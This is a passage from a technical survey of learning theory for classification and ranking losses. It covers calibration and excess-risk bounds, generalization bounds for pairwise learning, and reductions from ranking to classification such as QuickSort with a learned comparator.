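The best prediction is the more likely label. A suitable loss must therefore have its lowest conditional risk at a positive score when $\eta > 1/2$ and at a negative score when $\eta < 1/2$. Zhang gives the best scores for the common losses:

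| Loss | $\phi(u)$ | Best score | At $\eta=0.55$ | At $\eta=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | $\max(0,1-u)$ | sign of $2\eta-1$ | 1 | 1 |
| Squared | $(1-u)^2$ | $2\eta-1$ | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Exponential | $e^{-u}$ | $\tfrac12\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$ | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| Logistic | $\log(1+e^{-u})$ | $\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$ | 0.20 | 2.20 |

All four scores have the right sign. The last three also determine $\eta$, but the hinge score is the same for a 55% majority as for a 90% one.

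Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) formalized this observation in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*. Let $H(\eta)$ be the lowest conditional risk over all scores, and $H^-(\eta)$ the lowest over scores that are zero or have the wrong sign. A loss is classification-calibrated if $H^-(\eta) > H(\eta)$ for every $\eta \ne 1/2$. They proved that this condition is equivalent to consistency, so a loss that fails it at a single value of $\eta$ leads to the wrong classifier under some distribution.

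### A test at zero

Bartlett and his co-authors showed that a convex loss $\phi$ is classification-calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at a score of zero and $\phi'(0) < 0$.

To see why this is enough, differentiate the conditional risk at zero:

$$C_\eta'(0) = (2\eta-1)\,\phi'(0).$$

If $\eta > 1/2$, this slope is negative, so a small positive score has a lower risk than a score of zero. A convex function never falls below its tangent, so every negative score has a risk of at least $C_\eta(0) = \phi(0)$. The minimum is therefore at a positive score. For $\eta < 1/2$, the same argument applies with the signs reversed.

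The loss's slope at zero has to be negative. If it is zero, no score improves on a score of zero, whatever the value of $\eta$. If it is positive, the minimizing score has the wrong sign.

Differentiability matters because a kink in the loss at zero can keep the best score there. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss that equals $e^{-2u}$ for $u \le 0$ and $e^{-u}$ for $u > 0$, so its slope is $-2$ just left of zero and $-1$ just right of it. When $\eta = 0.6$, moving from zero to a small positive score reduces the expected loss by 0.6 per unit on the positive labels but increases it by 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 on the negative ones. Moving to a negative score increases the expected loss even faster, so the best score is exactly zero. The same happens for every $\eta$ between 1/3 and 2/3, so in that range the best score doesn't show which label is more likely.

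This loss is convex, decreasing and an upper bound on the classification error, so those three properties do not guarantee consistency. Every calibrated loss does become an upper bound after suitable scaling. Kinks away from 0 are harmless, so the hinge loss is calibrated despite its kink at 1. The squared loss is also calibrated, although it penalizes scores above 1. Convexity is not necessary for calibration, since the S-shaped loss $1-\tanh(u)$ is calibrated, but that loss is hard to minimize.

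### From excess loss to excess errors

Calibration guarantees the right classifier in the limit. To find out how many extra errors a classifier makes before the limit, write $t = |2\eta - 1|$ for the size of the majority at an input. A classifier that predicts the less likely label there has an error probability $t$ above the minimum. Averaging over inputs gives

$$R(f) - R^* = \mathbb E\big[\mathbf 1[f \text{ predicts the less likely label}]\; t(X)\big].$$

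At each such input, the tangent argument puts the conditional surrogate risk at $\phi(0)$ or more, while the lowest possible value is $H$. The excess surrogate risk there is therefore at least

$$\psi(t) = \phi(0) - H\!\left(\frac{1+t}{2}\right).$$

The function $\psi$ is convex and $\psi(0)=0$. Jensen's inequality, by which a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function, then gives

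$$\psi\big(R(f)-R^*\big) \;\le\; \mathbb E\big[\mathbf 1[f \text{ predicts the less likely label}]\,\psi(t(X))\big] \;\le\; R_\phi(f) - R_\phi^*.$$

Working out $\psi$ only requires the lowest conditional risk. For the logistic loss this is the entropy of the label, and subtracting it from $\log 2$ gives

$$\psi(t) = \tfrac12\big[(1+t)\log(1+t) + (1-t)\log(1-t)\big] = \frac{t^2}{2} + \frac{t^4}{12} + \dots \;\ge\; \frac{t^2}{2}.$$

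The last column of the table gives the largest excess classification error that is compatible with an excess surrogate risk of 0.005.

| Loss | $\phi(0)$ | $H$ as a function of $t$ | $\psi(t)$ | Largest excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | $1-t$ | $t$ | 0.005 |
| Squared | 1 | $1-t^2$ | $t^2$ | 0.071 |
| Exponential | 1 | $\sqrt{1-t^2}$ | $1-\sqrt{1-t^2}$ | 0.100 |
| Logistic | $\log 2$ | entropy | at least $t^2/2$ | 0.100 |

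An excess logistic risk of 0.005 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms) thus allows at most 10 extra errors per 100 predictions. A classifier can come close to this limit. If every input has $\eta = 0.55$ and the classifier gives each a score just below zero, it is wrong 55% of the time instead of 45%, yet its excess logistic risk is only 0.00501. Bartlett and colleagues proved that, for any loss and any $t$, some distribution comes arbitrarily close to the bound.

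Comparing the rows needs some care because doubling a loss also doubles its excess risk. But the difference in shape does not depend on scale. Halving the largest possible excess error requires halving the excess hinge risk, but reducing the excess logistic risk to about a quarter.

The bound also avoids the weakness of the upper-bound argument in the previous section, because it first subtracts the unavoidable part of the loss. When $\eta = 0.55$ everywhere, the lowest attainable logistic risk is 0.688. Dividing the loss by $\log 2$ turns it into an upper bound on the error, but even the lowest risk gives a bound of 99%, which is too high to be informative.

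### Fewer near-even inputs, faster progress

The worst cases for the logistic loss are inputs where the two labels are almost equally likely. A wrong prediction at such an input adds very little surrogate risk, so a classifier can make many of these errors while the total risk they add stays small. The guarantee improves if such inputs are rare.

Suppose no input has $\eta$ between 0.4 and 0.6, so $t \ge 0.2$ everywhere. A wrong prediction adds $t$ to the classification error and at least $t^2/2$ to the logistic risk, which is at least $t/10$. The excess error is therefore at most ten times the excess logistic risk. This lowers the bound on excess error from 0.10 to 0.05 when the excess logistic risk is 0.005, and from 0.032 to 0.005 when it is 0.0005.

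Bartlett and colleagues also cover the cases in between, using a condition introduced by Mammen and Tsybakov. Let the share of inputs with $\eta$ within $\varepsilon$ of 1/2 be at most a constant times $\varepsilon^\beta$. (Inputs with $\eta$ exactly 1/2 do not count, because neither prediction is wrong there.) For a loss whose $\psi$ grows like $t^2$, their theorem gives

$$R(f)-R^* \;\le\; \text{const}\cdot\big(R_\phi(f)-R_\phi^*\big)^{(1+\beta)/(2+\beta)}.$$

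When $\beta = 0$, there is no restriction and the exponent is 1/2. When $\beta = 1$, as when the values of $\eta$ are evenly spread around 1/2, the exponent is 2/3. It approaches 1 as $\beta$ grows. The person training the model can benefit from a larger exponent without knowing $\beta$.

So far the hinge loss looks best, but $\psi$ covers only one source of error. The surrogate's own excess risk also has to shrink as the sample grows. Bartlett and his co-authors proved that for a sufficiently curved loss and a simple convex class of models, this excess risk, excluding the part due to the limits of the class, can fall as fast as $1/n$, where $n$ is the sample size. For flatter losses, the rate they proved is slower and approaches $1/\sqrt n$.

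They checked the theory on artificial data with ten features, samples of 10 to 10,000 points and a family of losses with adjustable curvature. Every classifier's excess error stayed within the $\psi$ bound. The surrogate's excess risk fell at close to the predicted rate of $1/n$ for the two more curved losses they plotted. The flattest loss matched its predicted rate of about $n^{-0.7}$ less closely.

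### Smooth losses with a linear bound

The hinge loss has a linear bound but a kink, which slows gradient-based optimization. The logistic loss is smooth, but its bound involves a square root. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, proved that smooth margin losses generally have this square-root rate. A second-order expansion around zero shows where it comes from. For $\eta > 1/2$,

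$$C_\eta(u) \approx \phi(0) + t\,\phi'(0)\,u + \tfrac12\phi''(0)\,u^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \psi(t) \approx \frac{\phi'(0)^2}{2\,\phi''(0)}\,t^2.$$

For the logistic loss, $\phi'(0) = -1/2$ and $\phi''(0) = 1/4$, which gives $t^2/2$ again. The approximation fails if $\phi''(0) = 0$.

Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Linear-Core Surrogates*, use exactly this opening. Their loss is a straight line between $-1$ and $1$, joined to smooth curves on both sides. With logistic curves it is

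$$\phi(u) = \begin{cases} 2\log(1+e^{-1-u}) + 2 & u < -1,\\ 1 + 2\log 2 - u & -1 \le u \le 1,\\ 2\log(1+e^{1-u}) & u > 1.\end{cases}$$

The slopes match at both joins, so the loss is convex and has a continuous derivative. For $\eta > 1/2$ the conditional risk at $u=1$ is $\phi(0)-t$, which gives $\psi(t) \ge t$, as for the hinge loss. An excess risk of 0.005 again allows an excess error of at most 0.005. The best score is the best logistic score moved one unit further from zero, for example 1.20 instead of 0.20 when $\eta = 0.55$. This score therefore determines $\eta$, unlike the hinge score.

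Smoothness lets gradient methods approach the minimum at a rate of $1/T$ after $T$ steps, compared with $1/\sqrt T$ for the hinge loss. Mohri and Zhong extend the construction to many classes and to structured outputs such as sequences of tags. In an image classification test with corrupted labels, their loss beat the usual cross-entropy by 2.6%. They credit Cao and colleagues (2025) with an earlier smooth loss that has a linear rate, but that work defines its losses only implicitly, through an optimization problem. Mohri and Zhong's bounds also hold relative to some restricted classes of models, a kind of guarantee covered in a later section.

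In classification, a loss can therefore be smooth and still have a linear bound. But a loss with a straight section is not strictly convex, so it does not meet the condition that Bartlett and colleagues require for their fast sampling rates.

### Beyond two classes

In 2007 Steinwart defined calibration without relying on binary labels, in a form like the definition with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ in the first section. The largest $\delta$ that works for a given $\varepsilon$ is the smallest excess surrogate risk at which the excess target risk can be $\varepsilon$ or more. In binary classification with $\eta = 0.55$, the excess error at an input is either 0 or 0.1, so for the logistic loss this $\delta$ is 0.005 for every $\varepsilon$ up to 0.1. The same definition applies to ranking, where a list of items has many possible orders with different excess risks.

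The definition of calibration extends to new problems more easily than the positive results do. Ramaswamy and Agarwal (2014) recount in *Convex Calibration Dimension for Multiclass Loss Matrices* that researchers who extended the binary theory to more than two classes found that several widely used convex losses were not calibrated in that setting.

### One pair of items, then three

The binary theory applies directly to a single pair of items. Let $\eta$ be the share of people who prefer item $i$ to item $j$, and suppose that neither item is compared with anything else. RankNet's expected loss on the pair is $C_\eta(s_i - s_j)$ with the logistic penalty. This loss is smallest when the score difference is $\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$, which is positive exactly when the majority prefers $i$. The excess pairwise disagreement is at most the square root of twice the excess logistic risk. Ranking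 SVM and RankBoost also find the majority preference, since the hinge and exponential penalties are differentiable at zero with negative slope.

With three items, a model can no longer choose each score difference freely, because any two differences determine the third. In the jaguar mixture, 60% of people prefer the car maker's page B to the disambiguation page C, 60% prefer C to the encyclopaedia article A, and 60% prefer B to A. The best difference for each pair alone would be $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405$, but the compromise found earlier has differences of 0.27 between B and C, 0.27 between C and A, and 0.54 between B and A.

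The compromise still has the right order, but the gap in surrogate risk between it and a wrong order is now smaller. For B and C alone, the wrong order has an excess logistic risk of at least 0.0201. In the full list this minimum drops to 0.0135, because once B and C are tied, both can score exactly 0.405 above A.

The proof of calibration fails at the same point. With one pair, the slope of the conditional risk at a tie depends only on which item the majority prefers. In a longer list, the slope at a tie between B and C also includes terms from their pairs with A. Those terms can outweigh the majority preference between B and C, so that the minimizer scores the less preferred item higher. A later section gives a three-item example.

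## Learning from pairs that share items, 2005–2020

Calibration guarantees the right order only in the limit of infinite data, and it does not establish how much data a model needs to come close to that limit. A model trained with a calibrated loss can still rank poorly if it has seen too few items. Training with a miscalibrated loss can bring the model closer to the wrong ranking as the data grow.

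Pairwise training turns $m$ items into $m(m-1)/2$ pairs. Pairs that share an item are not independent, so standard error bounds, which assume independent examples, do not apply directly.

Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis (2008), in *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics*, studied this problem without queries, for a single population of items. Suppose a bank has records of $m$ past borrowers, chosen independently at random, each with features $X$ and a repayment record $Y$. The ranking risk $L(s)$ of a scoring function $s$ is the probability that it puts two random borrowers in the wrong order. The natural estimate is the share of misordered pairs in the sample:

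$$L_m(s) = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathbf 1\big[(Y_i - Y_j)(s(X_i)-s(X_j)) < 0\big].$$

Statisticians call an average over all pairs in a sample a U-statistic.

### Why the number of pairs is misleading

Hoeffding's inequality covers averages of $N$ independent quantities between 0 and 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, such an average is within

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

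of its expected value. A sample of 1,000 borrowers has 499,500 pairs. If they were independent, the estimate for one fixed scoring function would have a 95% margin of 0.002.

This margin is far too small, because changing one borrower can affect 999 pairs at once. Suppose the scoring function puts the most reliable 10% of borrowers at the bottom and makes no other mistakes. It misorders a pair when exactly one of the two borrowers is in this group, so the ranking risk is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. If the sample contains 110 borrowers from this group instead of 100, the estimate rises from 0.180 to 0.196. A difference of ten is ordinary, since the standard deviation is 9.5, but it moves the estimate by eight times the supposed margin. The estimate stays within the margin only when the sample contains 99, 100 or 101 borrowers from this group, which happens about 13% of the time instead of 95%.

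### Averaging over disjoint pairs

Hoeffding also found a valid bound by dividing the pairs into groups in which no item appears twice. Similarly, in a round-robin tournament, a thousand players can all meet each other in 999 rounds of 500 games, with each player playing once per round. The 500 pairs in a round are independent, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to the round with $N = 500$.

The rounds depend on each other, but averaging them does no harm. Let $V_r$ be the share of misordered pairs in round $r$ minus its expected value. Because the exponential function is convex, for every $\lambda$

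$$\mathbb E\, \exp\Big(\lambda \cdot \tfrac{1}{999}\sum_r V_r\Big) \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{999}\sum_r \mathbb E\, e^{\lambda V_r} \;=\; \mathbb E\, e^{\lambda V_1}.$$

The proof of Hoeffding's inequality uses only an upper bound on the last expression, so the inequality for one round also holds for the average of all rounds. Clémençon and his co-authors average over all orderings of the items instead of a fixed schedule, which also works for odd $m$. With $\lfloor m/2 \rfloor = 500$ pairs, the 95% margin is 0.061, about 32 times the false margin. In the bank example, 95% of samples stay within about 0.03, so the valid margin is about twice as wide as necessary.

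The margin treats the other 499,000 pairs as if they added nothing. Another result of Hoeffding's shows when they help. Let $h(x)$ be the probability that a pair containing item $x$ is misordered, minus the overall ranking risk. (If the labels are random, $h$ depends on the label as well.) Then

$$L_m(s) - L(s) = \frac{2}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m h(X_i) + W,$$

where the standard deviation of $W$ is only of order $1/m$. In the bank example, $h$ is 0.72 for reliable borrowers and −0.08 for the others. The sum has a standard deviation of 0.015 and $W$ one of 0.0003, so nearly all the error comes from which borrowers are in the sample. If errors are spread evenly over the items, $h$ is close to zero and using all pairs makes the estimate much more precise.

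### From a fixed scoring function to a trained one

Training picks the scoring function that does best on the sample, so its error there is usually lower than on new data. A bound that covers all $K$ candidate functions at once replaces $\ln(2/\delta)$ with $\ln(2K/\delta)$. For a million candidates and 1,000 items, the margin grows from 0.061 to 0.132.

For infinite classes, Clémençon and colleagues proved that the scoring function $\hat s$ with the fewest misordered pairs in the sample satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

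$$L(\hat s) - \inf_{s} L(s) \;\le\; c\,\sqrt{\frac{V}{m}} + 4\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{m-1}}.$$

Here the infimum is over the class, $c$ is a constant, and $V$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of pairs for which the class can produce every combination of orders.

Finding $\hat s$ is usually too hard, so they also analyzed convex losses such as those of RankBoost and Ranking SVM. The excess surrogate risk within a class again shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$ when the class is simple enough and its values stay between $-B$ and $B$. Reaching the best possible risk requires $B$ to grow with the sample, but slowly enough that $B^2\,|\phi'(-B)|/\sqrt m$ goes to zero. For the hinge and logistic penalties, $B$ must grow more slowly than $m^{1/4}$, which is about 32 at a million items. For the exponential penalty, which is very steep on badly misordered pairs, $B$ must grow more slowly than $\tfrac12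 \ln m$, which is about 7 at the same sample size.

The square-root bound for the logistic loss, which comes from binary classification, makes the guarantee improve even more slowly as items are added. If the excess logistic risk falls like $1/\sqrt m$, the bound on excess misordered pairs falls like $m^{-1/4}$, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many items, compared with four times as many for the hinge loss.

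Clémençon and his co-authors let the model give each pair its own value $f(x,x')$, so their consistency result does not remove the difficulty with three items. The best model that uses score differences, as RankNet does, may have a higher surrogate risk than the best $f$, in which case the theorem does not apply.

### Bounds for the AUC

When items are either relevant or irrelevant, the AUC compares only pairs with one of each. Agarwal, Graepel and colleagues (2005), in *Generalization Bounds for the Area Under the ROC Curve*, bounded its error with McDiarmid's inequality. This inequality applies to any function of independent inputs that changes little when one input changes. Replacing one of the $n_+$ relevant items changes the AUC by at most $1/n_+$, and replacing one of the $n_-$ irrelevant items changes it by at most $1/n_-$. Hence, for a fixed scoring function,

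$$P\big(\lvert \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{sample}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{true}}\rvert \ge \varepsilon\big) \;\le\; 2\exp\left(-\frac{2\,n_+ n_-\,\varepsilon^2}{n_+ + n_-}\right).$$

The tournament argument also applies here, with the smaller of $n_+$ and $n_-$ as the number of disjoint pairs. The table gives both 95% margins for 1,000 items.

| Relevant / irrelevant | Pairs | McDiarmid | Disjoint pairs |
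|---|---|---|---|
| 500 / 500 | 250,000 | 0.086 | 0.061 |
| 100 / 900 | 90,000 | 0.143 | 0.136 |
| 10 / 990 | 9,900 | 0.432 | 0.429 |

The margin depends mostly on the number of items of the rarer kind. With ten relevant items, neither bound can distinguish an excellent scoring function from a nearly random one. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that a test set needs four times as many examples for the AUC as for a classifier's error rate if relevant and irrelevant items are equally common, and 101 times as many if 1% of the items are relevant.

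These are worst cases over all distributions. For a true AUC of 0.9 and 500 items of each kind, the standard deviation can range from 0.0006 to 0.013. Agarwal and her co-authors therefore suggest estimating the variance from the data, for example by resampling, although the resulting intervals are only approximate. Their bound for trained scoring functions is looser still. It depends on how many patterns of wins, ties and losses between relevant and irrelevant items the class of scoring functions can produce. With 500 items of each kind, the margin is 0.37 even if the class can produce only one pattern.

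Usunier, Amini and Gallinari (2005), in *Generalization error bounds for classifiers trained with interdependent data*, developed a more general framework for dependent examples computed from independent ones. *Chromatic PAC-Bayes Bounds and Non-IID Data* traces their approach through work on graph coloring to Hoeffding's U-statistics. Each pair is a point in a graph, and a line connects any two pairs that share an item. Coloring the graph so that connected points have different colors divides the pairs into groups. Pairs in the same group share no items, so they are independent. The method therefore also works when the data contain only some of the possible pairs.

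### Stability of the training method

Bounds based on the complexity of a class often don't apply to kernel methods, which search very large classes but penalize complicated functions. Agarwal and Niyogi (2009), in *Generalization Bounds for Ranking Algorithms via Algorithmic Stability*, instead measured how much the trained model depends on any one item. A training method has stability $\beta(m)$ if replacing one of the $m$ items never changes the trained model's loss on any pair by more than $\beta(m)$. If the loss is at most $M$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

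$$R \;\le\; \hat R + 2\beta(m) + \big(m\,\beta(m) + M\big)\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{m}},$$

where $\hat R$ is the average loss on the training pairs and $R$ is the expected loss on a new pair. The term $2\beta(m)$ appears because a pair has two items. Replacing a training pair with a new pair takes two replacements, each of which changes the loss by at most $\beta(m)$.

The misordering count itself is not stable, since a tiny change in two nearly equal scores can reverse their order. Agarwal and Niyogi therefore used a continuous loss that is never smaller than the misordering loss. They showed that a kernel method that minimizes a convex pairwise loss plus $\lambda\lVert f\rVert^2$ has a stability proportional to $1/(\lambda m)$. For the hinge loss, with labels between 0 and 1 and a kernel bounded by 1, the result is

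$$R \;\le\; \hat R + \frac{32}{\lambda m} + \left(\frac{16}{\lambda}+1\right)\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$ and 95% confidence, the terms after $\hat R$ add up to 1.35 for 1,000 items and 0.04 for a million. The loss cannot exceed 1, so the bound is useless at 1,000 items.

A smaller $\lambda$ lets the model fit better but makes it less stable. The last term is of order $1/(\lambda\sqrt m)$, while the penalty typically adds about $\lambda$ to the excess risk. The best compromise is $\lambda \approx m^{-1/4}$, which gives an excess risk of the same order. Lei, Ledent and Kloft (2020), in *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Pairwise Learning*, improved the dependence on stability by a factor of up to $\sqrt m$. The last term then becomes about $1/(\lambda m)$, up to logarithmic factors, so $\lambda$ and the excess risk can both shrink to about $1/\sqrt m$. For a million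 items, this lowers the order of the excess risk bound from 0.03 to 0.001, ignoring constants. Lei and colleagues also introduced an average version of stability that gives better bounds when noise is low.

Later work extends these results to particular optimization methods, such as randomized coordinate descent (*Stability-based Generalization Analysis of Randomized Coordinate Descent for Pairwise Learning*, 2025). But stability analyses generally assume convexity, as *Learning Rates for Nonconvex Pairwise Learning* (2021) notes, so they do not cover most neural ranking models and reward models.

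### When the error falls faster than $1/\sqrt m$

The bound of order $1/\sqrt m$ allows for the worst distribution. Clémençon and his co-authors proved a better one for cases where a scoring function close to the best also has a small variance. Let $\Lambda(s) = L(s) - L^*$ be the excess ranking risk. Redefine $h_s(x)$ to measure how much more often $s$ misorders pairs containing $x$ than the best rule does, again minus the average. If $\mathrm{Var}(h_s) \le c\,\Lambda(s)^\alpha$ for every $s$ in the class, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

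$$L(\hat s) - L^* \;\le\; 2\Big(\inf_s L(s) - L^*\Big) + C\left(\frac{V\log(m/\delta)}{m}\right)^{1/(2-\alpha)}.$$

When $\alpha = 0$, the last term is again about $1/\sqrt m$. When $\alpha = 1$, it is about $(\log m)/m$.

The condition is fairly mild. Suppose each borrower either repays or defaults, and let $\eta(x)$ be the probability of repaying. Ranking by $\eta$ gives the best AUC, as a later section explains. If the values of $\eta$ have a bounded density, the condition holds for any $\alpha$ below 1. To see why, suppose they are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a borrower is misordered with the nearest 10% of the others, the gaps in $\eta$ are at most 0.05 and average 0.025, so that borrower's excess risk rises by 0.0025. Misordering the nearest 20% adds 0.01, four times as much. A scoring function with a small excess risk therefore cannot misorder many borrowers with a large share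 of the others, which keeps the variance of $h_s$ small.

The extra pairs allow a weaker assumption. If the bank used only 500 disjoint pairs from its 1,000 borrowers, the same argument would require a minimum gap between any two different values of $\eta$, which rules out continuous distributions. Fast rates also hold when the features determine the label exactly, and in regression models with normally distributed noise of bounded variance, as long as the average label has a bounded density. *On Pairwise Quantile Regression* (2026) proves a rate of $(\log m)/m$ for predicting quantiles of a quantity defined on two items, for which the strongest form of the variance condition always holds.

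The fast-rate theorem for ranking applies to the scoring function that misorders the fewest pairs in the sample, not to the minimizer of a convex loss. Its bound on excess error also includes twice the gap in error between the best scoring function in the class and the best possible rule. If that gap is 5 percentage points, the bound never drops below 10 points, however large the sample.

### Sampling pairs and training reward models

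Because so many pairs overlap, a model can often learn from a fraction of them. *Doing well with less! On Sampling Techniques for Empirical Pairwise Loss Estimation/Minimization* (2026) uses methods from survey sampling, which select pairs with unequal probabilities and weight them to correct for this. Selection rules that reduce the variance of the estimated loss also tighten the bound on the trained model's excess risk. *Randomized Pairwise Learning with Adaptive Sampling* (2025) studies stochastic gradient descent in which the distribution for sampling pairs changes during training. Its bound grows with the distance between this distribution and one fixed in advance, usually the uniform distribution.

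The comparisons used to train reward models are similarly dependent, because people often rank several answers to the same prompt. In the 2022 InstructGPT paper, about an early language model trained on human preferences, OpenAI's researchers reported that shuffling all the comparisons into one dataset made the reward model overfit. They instead put all comparisons from one prompt into a single batch element, so the model processed them together.

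If a person ranks nine answers, for example, the ranking gives 36 comparisons, with each answer in eight of them. After shuffling, these eight usually fall into different batches, so one pass through the data updates the model on the same answer up to eight times. Putting all 36 comparisons in one batch reduces this to one update per pass. It also saves computation, because the model scores each answer once instead of scoring two answers for every comparison. RankNet's developers saved time in the same way when they summed the gradients for each document.

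The 36 comparisons among nine answers remain dependent even when grouped. At most four of the pairs can be disjoint, and even those share a prompt and an annotator. So for performance on new prompts, the number of independent examples is closer to the number of prompts than to the number of comparisons.

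## Turning pairwise predictions into a ranking, 2007–2010

RankNet and the other pairwise methods described so far give each item one score, so their predictions for different pairs never contradict each other. Another approach is to train a classifier that takes two items and predicts which should come first. It can treat every pair as a separate problem, but its predictions may form a cycle, as Herbrich and his co-authors noted. A second step then has to turn them into a ranking.

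Cohen, Schapire and Singer introduced this two-stage approach in 1999. Finding the ranking that disagrees with the fewest of the classifier's predictions is NP-hard, so they used a faster greedy method. Their guarantee allowed a loss of 1/2, which a random ranking also achieves when items are labeled only as relevant or irrelevant. From 2007 on, two groups proved much better guarantees by counting a ranking's mistakes against the true labels instead of its disagreements with the classifier's predictions.

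### Ranking by number of wins

Balcan, Bansal and colleagues (2007), in *Robust Reductions from Ranking to Classification*, studied lists of relevant and irrelevant items, with one minus the AUC as the loss. Only mixed pairs, which have one item of each kind, affect this loss. Their method has two steps:

1. Train a classifier on the mixed pairs of the training lists to predict which item is the relevant one.
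2. For a new list, run the classifier on every pair, count how many times each item wins, and sort the items by wins.

They proved that, for every distribution and every classifier,

$$\text{excess AUC loss} \;\le\; 2 \times \text{excess classification error}.$$

Suppose the classifier is wrong on 25% of mixed pairs, and noise makes errors on 20% of mixed pairs unavoidable. The ranking's AUC is then at most 10 percentage points below the best possible.

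Classifying single items gives no comparable guarantee. If one page in 1,000 is relevant and a classifier labels every page irrelevant, it is wrong on only 0.1% of the pages. But all the pages are tied, so the relevant one may be ranked last, which gives an AUC of zero. Ranking by wins can put that page last only if the pair classifier is wrong on at least half of the 999 pairs that include it.

For a small example, add a used-car dealer's page D to the three "jaguar" pages. For a user who wants the animal, the encyclopaedia article A and the disambiguation page C are relevant, while D and the car maker's page B are not. Suppose the classifier puts A before B, B before C, C before A, and all three before D. It is wrong on one of the four mixed pairs, since B should not beat C. (Its answer for C and A does not matter, because both are relevant.)

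A, B and C have two wins each and D has none, so D comes last and the order of the other three depends on how we break the tie. The ranking has no mistakes if B comes third, but if B comes first, two of the four mixed pairs are wrong, twice as many as the classifier got wrong.

### Where the factor of two comes from

Let $y_i$ be 1 if item $i$ is relevant and 0 otherwise, and let $N$ be the number of mixed pairs in the list. Putting $j$ above $i$ adds $1/N$ to the loss if only $i$ is relevant, while the opposite order adds $1/N$ if only $j$ is. The expected difference between the two costs is

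$$\mathbb E\left[\frac{y_i - y_j}{N}\right] = a_i - a_j, \qquad a_i = \mathbb E\left[\frac{y_i}{N}\right].$$

The best ranking therefore sorts the items by $a_i$. Number the items in that order. If a ranking or a classifier gets the pair $i < j$ wrong, its excess loss rises by $a_i - a_j$, which is the sum of the gaps $a_k - a_{k+1}$ between $i$ and $j$. Adding up over all pairs gives

$$\text{excess AUC loss} = \sum_k G_k\,(a_k - a_{k+1}), \qquad \text{excess classification error} = \sum_k F_k\,(a_k - a_{k+1}).$$

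Of the pairs with one item among the top $k$ and one below, the ranking gets $G_k$ wrong and the classifier gets $F_k$ wrong. It is enough to show that $G_k \le 2F_k$ for every $k$.

This is now a problem about tournaments. Call the top $k$ items strong and the rest weak. Weak items can match the strong ones in wins only if they beat some of them, because the games among the weak items supply a fixed number of wins. Suppose two strong items and three weak ones play a tournament in which every item wins twice. The weak items have six wins in total but play only three games among themselves, so the other three wins must be against strong items. Because all five items are tied, sorting by wins may get all six strong–weak pairs wrong, which is twice the number of games that strong items lost to weak ones. Balcan and colleagues proved that this ratio never exceeds two. They averaged similar win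 counts until at most three different values were left, then checked the inequality for that case.

Solving the NP-hard problem would not improve the constant. Suppose the classifier is wrong on $f$ mixed pairs. Ranking $A$ contradicts as few of its predictions as possible. Ranking $B$ puts all relevant items first and contradicts as few predictions as possible within each group. On mixed pairs, $B$ contradicts exactly $f$ predictions. $A$ has at least as many contradictions as $B$ within the groups and no more in total, so it has at most $f$ on mixed pairs. Every mixed pair that $A$ gets wrong is either one of these contradictions or one of the classifier's $f$ errors, so $A$ gets at most $2f$ mixed pairs wrong.

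### QuickSort with a learned comparator

Ailon and Mohri (2007), in *An Efficient Reduction of Ranking to Classification*, reduced the factor from two to one with a randomized version of the sorting algorithm QuickSort, using the classifier to make the comparisons. QuickSort picks a random item as the pivot, puts the items that beat it on its left and the others on its right, and then sorts each side the same way. It always produces a ranking, even if the classifier's comparisons contain cycles.

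The four jaguar pages give these results:

| First pivot (probability 1/4 each) | Ranking | Mixed pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| A | C, A, B, D | 0 |
| B | A, B, C, D | 1 |
| C | B, C, A, D | 2 |
| D | one of the three above, with equal probability | 1 on average |

QuickSort makes one mistake on average, the same number as the classifier. The two numbers are equal for any list of relevant and irrelevant items. When one of two items is the pivot, QuickSort follows the classifier's answer for that pair. Otherwise, a third item is the pivot that separates them. If the classifier's answers for the three items don't form a cycle, QuickSort still orders the pair as the classifier does. If they form a cycle, QuickSort reverses one of the three answers, each with the same probability. When a cycle contains both relevant and irrelevant items, one item differs from the other two. The classifier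 ranks that item above one of them and below the other, so it is right on one mixed pair and wrong on the other. QuickSort is therefore as likely to correct a mistake as to create one, and the average number of mistakes stays the same.

Ailon and Mohri also proved that QuickSort's expected excess AUC loss is at most the excess classification error. If a classifier is wrong on 25% of mixed pairs and there is no noise, QuickSort puts at most 25% of them in the wrong order on average, while ranking by wins guarantees only at most 50%, which is no better than a random ranking.

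No deterministic method can guarantee a factor below two. Suppose the classifier puts A before B, B before C and C before A, and the method ranks them A, B, C. If C is the only relevant item, the classifier is wrong on one mixed pair and the ranking is wrong on two. Whichever order the method chooses, some labeling has the same effect.

The guarantee holds only on average over QuickSort's random choices. In the four-page example, a single run has a one-in-three chance of making two mistakes. Each of the three possible rankings contradicts exactly one of the classifier's answers, so we cannot choose among them using those answers alone. Balcan and colleagues asked for a bound on the variance, and Ailon and Mohri left high-probability bounds to future work.

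QuickSort is also faster than counting wins. For $n$ items, it calls the classifier on the order of $n \log n$ times on average, even when the predictions contain cycles. With 1,000 items and no cycles, this is about 11,000 calls, compared with 499,500. A search engine that needs only the top $k$ results can skip the parts of the list that cannot contain them, which reduces the average to the order of $k \log k + n$ calls.

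*Preference-based learning to rank* (Ailon and Mohri, 2010) extended the results to classifiers that output a confidence instead of a yes or no. If the classifier gives item $i$ a 70% chance of beating the pivot, QuickSort puts $i$ to the left of the pivot with probability 0.7. The same guarantees hold if the classifier's loss also uses these fractional values.

### What the guarantees assume

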